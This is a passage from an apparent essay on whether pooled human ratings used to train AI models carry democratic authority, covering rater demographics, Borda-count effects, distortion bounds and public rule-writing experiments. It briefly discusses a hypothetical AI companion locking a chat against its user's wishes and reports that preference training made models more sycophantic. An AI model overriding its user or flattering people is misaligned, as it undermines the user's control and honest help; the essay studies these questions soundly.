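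The companion would also need a good record when it disagreed with her. For several weeks, a developer could leave the chat open but have the companion note each time it would have locked it against a user's wishes. Those users could be asked the next afternoon what they would have preferred. If they agreed with the companion in 55 of 100 cases, locking the chat would have been wrong 45 times, however accurate its predictions were on other nights.

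That test treats the afternoon answer as correct, which the developer can't prove. The woman can settle the question herself by telling the companion one afternoon to close the chat at midnight and ignore her if she objects.

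## Whether pooled ratings carry the authority of a vote

A rater who prefers one answer to another helps decide how an assistant will treat other people, whereas a woman who tells her AI companion to close the chat at midnight decides only for herself. In this respect the rater is like a voter, who helps decide the laws others live under. If pooled ratings worked like a vote, they might bind even people who think the result is wrong, as Estlund and Thomas Christiano believe a democratic decision can.

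### Who takes part

Developers collect ratings from whoever they can recruit, whereas an election starts with a list of people entitled to vote. Kirk and colleagues compared the 1,500 people who gave ratings for their *PRISM* dataset with the raters behind earlier models.

| | Raters for an early Anthropic assistant | InstructGPT contractors | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People described | 28, who gave over 80 per cent of the feedback | 19 of about 40 | 1,500 |
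| Living in the United States | 100 per cent | 17 per cent | 26 per cent |
| University degree | 71 per cent | 89 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Under 35 | 46 per cent | 74 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 55 or older | 0 | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| White | 68 per cent | 32 per cent | 65 per cent |

These figures are a few years old, and developers have since published less about their annotators. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The companies mostly explained what they asked annotators to do, but gave few details of how they chose or trained them, or how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the results. It was often unclear who had decided what the models should aim for.

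Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers in a trial task. This makes sense if the contractors' job is to apply the researchers' standard, much as an exam board wants markers who agree with the chief examiner, but it would be scandalous to choose voters in an election this way.

PRISM is the most serious attempt to widen the pool. Its participants were born in 75 countries, and its British and American samples roughly matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. But almost half of all participants lived in Britain or the United States, and everyone had to be fluent in English and find paid work online. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn of a continuing "tyranny" of the English-speaking crowdworker.

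To test how much it matters who is asked, they also repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite of 21 models, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the whole sample but worse ones for people who were not white, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have seen no reason to change the panel.

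No panel could have pleased everyone. Among the American participants, the most popular model was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared beside up to three others.

### What raters know and what they can change

Voters usually know what they are voting on. A paid rater comparing two letters to a landlord may not know which model her choice will train or how it will affect the model's behavior on other tasks. In PRISM's consent form, the researchers told participants that they wanted to understand people's preferences and would release the data for future research. They did not ask participants to decide how an assistant should treat anyone else, or claim that participants had done so. A participant could therefore consent without intending to make that decision.

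Pooled ratings also don't give each person equal weight. Each comparison counts once in training, so a person who makes 1,000 comparisons has 100 times the influence of a person who makes ten. Among Anthropic's early raters, 28 people supplied most of the data. With thumbs ratings, the users who press the buttons most have the most influence, and most users may never press them. A developer can also discard ratings that look careless. Some unequal weighting is defensible. For example, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a model writes text that particularly affects that group. But the developer chooses the weights, and raters rarely learn what they are.

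Raters normally work alone, so a rater who likes a joke about debt won't hear from someone in debt who might change her mind. Kirk and colleagues note that people who talk in a group may reach different conclusions from people questioned one at a time.

Voters who regret a decision can usually try to reverse it at the next election. PRISM participants could withdraw their data within 14 days and can also ask to have their entries removed. That protects their privacy, but it doesn't undo what a model has already learned. A dissatisfied user can put pressure on a company by switching to another assistant, but switching doesn't give the user a vote on how the company is run.

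The tenant's landlord has even less say. An assistant may write hundreds of thousands of letters to landlords, and users can reward the ones that frighten landlords into paying. The landlords never get to rate the letters. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone an AI system will affect, including small children and animals, who would need someone to speak for them. Elections also leave people out, since a country's laws can hurt foreigners who can't vote there. But a developer that claims its model reflects what people want has usually asked only the model's users.

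### A majority that outweighs a larger harm

Suppose an assistant can give money advice with a joke about being broke (answer A) or without it (answer B). The joke mildly amuses 60 per cent of people and humiliates the other 40 per cent. Call A worth +2 to the first group and −10 to the second, and B worth 0 to everyone. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of comparisons that A wins is:

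0.6 × 1 / (1 + e^-2) + 0.4 × 1 / (1 + e^10) = 0.53

Its average value is:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.8

The reward model's only information is that A wins slightly more often, so it scores A about 0.11 points higher. Training can magnify this small lead.

Making the joke crueller hardly affects the result.

| Worth of A to the 40 per cent | Comparisons A wins | Average value of A |
|---|---|---|
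| −3 | 55 per cent | 0 |
| −10 | 53 per cent | −2.8 |
| −100 | 53 per cent | −38.8 |

Someone who dislikes an answer by 10 points rejects it practically every time, so disliking it more would hardly change her choices. In principle, asking her the same question repeatedly would reveal how strongly she feels, because the formula implies that she will occasionally pick it by mistake. But at −10 she would do so only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

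A referendum would have made the same choice, by 60 to 40, because it also ignores how strongly people feel. But a losing minority in a democracy can campaign, offer the majority a deal, appeal to a court or try again, whereas in a pool of anonymous ratings nobody learns that there was a minority.

### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule a reward model follows when raters differ in ways that are missing from the model's input. They call these differences hidden context. A rater's income is hidden context if it affects her choice but the reward model receives only the question and the answers. Her mood and her understanding of the instructions can also be hidden context.

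Researchers have proved that, with enough data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. This matches the voting method of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. The rule follows from fitting one set of scores to everyone's comparisons, even if nobody at the AI company chose it.

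Their example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out. This saves most students a few lines of reading, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford to go.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people's disagreements are just noise of the same kind for every answer, the Borda order normally matches the order by average value. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when people disagree because of something like an occasional slip of attention. It is risky when one answer matters enormously to a particular group, as with the joke and the grant.

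Another weakness of Borda is that the result can depend on what else is on the ballot. Suppose three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add C, a slightly worse copy of B. The three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points and B gets 7. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Conitzer and colleagues think this matters for chatbots because a model often produces several nearly identical answers.

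The developer's choice of which answers to show can have the same effect. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues extend the Borda result to direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model. Their example has two equally common types of user and three answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
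| Worth to the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 is best on average. If answer 3 makes up 2 per cent of the answers that raters see, the trained model favours answer 2. If answer 3 makes up 4 per cent, the model favours answer 1, which does better than answer 2 against answer 3. This happens even with unlimited ratings. An election official who could change the winner by printing one candidate's name on a few more ballots would have too much power. The developer has similar power over which answer the model favours, and might not know it.

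### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction with the trained model

Each person's satisfaction with an answer runs from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 means that people are on average as satisfied as they could have been, and a distortion of 2 means that they are half as satisfied. As in Boltzmann rationality, a higher β means that people choose less randomly.

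The joke example fits this scale if −10 becomes 0 and +2 becomes 1, which makes β equal to 12. Average satisfaction is then 0.83 without the joke and 0.60 with it, so choosing the joke has a distortion of about 1.4.

Other cases can be much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

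(β / 2) × (1 + e^-β) / (1 − e^-β)

When β is 12, this comes to 6. In the proof, a small minority cares intensely about one answer and everyone else slightly prefers any of the others. The groups' sizes are balanced so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The ratings are then indistinguishable from coin tosses, so no method of combining them can find the answer that the minority needs.

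RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF's worst case for β = 12 is between 6 and 36. If training has to keep the model close to its starting behaviour, as it usually does, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare each of two answers, A and B, with a third that the model is hardly allowed to give. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how each does against the third answer, even though the model is really choosing between A and B.

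A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a limit on how far training can move the model. A model trained this way would still tell the joke, because the joke wins 53 per cent of the time.

These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often real ratings come close to them. Gölz and colleagues also assume that one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's, which is a moral judgment, as the earlier argument over Harsanyi's weights showed. But the results rule out a common defence of pooling, that with enough raters the model will at least satisfy people on average. They also apply to leaderboards such as Arena, which fits the same formula to votes from people with very different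 tasks, so its top model need not serve the average visitor best.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical effect of hidden context in a public Anthropic dataset. Raters had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into doing something harmful. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52 per cent of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25 per cent.

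They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13 per cent, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers was only 2 percentage points lower than the pooled model's. So a developer can sometimes detect that raters disagree without knowing who they are or why they disagree, but it still has to decide what to do about it.

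### Choosing the rule on purpose

Maximising average satisfaction is not obviously fair either. Someone who rates an answer −10 may be humiliated by it, or may be a bigot who objects to a polite description of a neighbour's religion. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If extreme scores carry more weight, people also have a reason to exaggerate.

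Conitzer and colleagues give a simple example of how a rater can gain by misreporting her view. Two raters score an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If she reports 3, the average is 5. If she reports 0, it falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. If the developer used the median, the middle score, the result would be 6 whatever she reported. But it would also stay at 6 if the answer really were a disaster for her.

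Conitzer and colleagues argue more broadly that developers already combine people's preferences and should choose openly how to do it. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual opinions into a collective decision, has compared rules for doing this since the 1950s. In its best-known result, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can accept every possible set of individual rankings, always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair only by how people rank that pair, unless one person dictates the outcome. Every rule therefore gives something up, and reasonable rules can disagree, as Conitzer and colleagues show with 23 voters.

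| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Which option the raters wanted here depends on the rule used to combine their rankings. C wins a Borda count with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. A wins if the option with the fewest first places drops out and its voters move to their next choice. B wins under ranked pairs, which starts from the largest head-to-head majorities and discards the ones that conflict with them.

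Conitzer and colleagues propose several changes to training. A developer could show each question to a jury instead of one rater and combine the jury's rankings by a stated rule. It could also train a model to predict how people with different backgrounds would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a sample that represents everyone affected. They expect these changes to make systems fairer, less likely to miss something important, and more widely accepted. They are proposing a research agenda, and don't report a trained model that shows these benefits.

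The second proposal relies on simulated people, who may be poor substitutes for real ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Leqi and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to try four models without knowing which was which. They also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but predicted individual judgments far less accurately than the real participants' own consistency would allow. They also raised different topics, resembled one another more than real people do, and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. A simulated jury might correctly identify the most popular answer but miss the people for whom that answer is very bad.

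### Giving different people different answers

When an answer affects only the user, people who disagree about what they want don't need to settle it by vote. An assistant can joke with users who enjoy jokes and not with others, just as people who disagree about dinner can go to different restaurants.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that learns from one comparison per person and gives every group on a list the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. The groups can overlap, so one person could count as both a student and a parent. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Somebody still has to draw up the list, and the guarantee doesn't cover a group that is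 left off it, such as people in debt.

The returning PRISM participants provide some evidence of how much this could help. Of the four models they compared, one had learned from each person's own earlier ratings and another from everyone's pooled ratings. People preferred both to an ordinary version of the model, but liked the personalised one only slightly better than the pooled one. People may agree more than the theory suggests, or each may have given too few ratings for a model to learn their distinctive preferences. Both kinds of training also made the model more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, so a broader panel did not solve the problem that people's approval may not last.

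Personalisation doesn't help the landlord, because even if the landlord and the tenant each have an assistant that suits them, each still receives letters written with the other's assistant.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Some developers have asked members of the public what rules a model should follow, a question closer to those that voters or legislators decide. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

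The researchers kept statements that people in different opinion groups supported, merged similar ones and rewrote them in a form suitable for training. About half of the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Models trained on the two versions did about equally well in tests of mathematics, language, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for Claude 3.

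These participants knew they were proposing rules for an AI and could raise subjects the company had not thought of. Their constitution is therefore better evidence than pooled ratings of what Americans want from a model. It is weaker as a source of authority than as evidence. Anthropic's staff and their partners decided which statements to remove and how to word the rest, and Anthropic could choose which principles to adopt. Participants also voted without discussing the statements. And the process sought broad support, so it left out the most divisive questions, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights. Schuster and Kilov would point out that those are the questions on which people most need a legitimate way to decide.

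OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and later formed a team to work on what it calls collective alignment. In August 2025 it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked answers to contested requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would recommend and found that the two mostly agreed. Its staff then reviewed the disagreements, changed some passages of the Spec and left others as they were.

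This is a sensible way to check whether a written standard matches what people think when they see it applied. It also led to changes in the document OpenAI uses to guide its models, though these do not show how much a model's behaviour changed. Its authority resembles that of a public consultation, since the company chose the questions and could reject any answer it didn't like.

One of OpenAI's ten grants went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit whose researchers wanted to collect people's values instead of their preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a trial with 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each participant how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a girl considering an abortion, and kept asking until it could describe what the participant thought the AI should pay attention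 to. Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from one of these values to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers drew an arrow between two values when enough people agreed, and called the resulting map a moral graph.

The values with the most arrows pointing to them often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion themselves, though nobody had named them as experts in advance. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out on top.

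The method partly answers Tan and colleagues' complaint that a preference leaves out its reasons. Participants could also recognise someone else's view as better than their own, which they can't do by clicking on answer A. But a chatbot helped put the values into words and another model wrote the stories, so either could have nudged people towards agreement. If participants feel fairly treated, that is good evidence that they find the process acceptable, but weaker evidence that people who never heard of it would. The trial covered three requests and produced a graph, not a trained model.

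Participants in these experiments mostly dealt with a website or a chatbot, but those in Meta's 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, talked to each other. The 1,545 participants, recruited in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, put questions to experts and answered the same survey before and after. Most supported letting chatbots behave in humanlike ways or use past conversations, provided users knew about it.

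Considered opinions of this kind are probably better evidence of what people would want if informed than quick ratings are. They may still depend on who wrote the briefing and which experts attended. Meta also chose the subject and was not obliged to follow the results, which were recommendations about principles rather than changes to a model.

Kirk and colleagues criticize participation in AI more generally, including their own efforts, as thin, because people usually comment on systems whose purposes others have already fixed, and those who give feedback rarely share in the profits. They think participation works only if people are heard as well as asked. Chalkidis likewise objects that companies largely set the aims of alignment by themselves. A defender of the experiments can fairly reply that a company that listens voluntarily is better than one that doesn't, and that no elected body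 has yet offered to write rules for how an assistant gives advice about abortion.

A company could give up some of that control without waiting for a parliament to act. For letters about withheld deposits, it could pick a panel of tenants and landlords by lot and let them hear from housing lawyers. It could promise in advance to adopt any lawful rule the panel agreed on, until a new panel reviewed it a year later. Raters would still have to judge whether each letter followed the rule, and the company could reasonably choose them for their accuracy.
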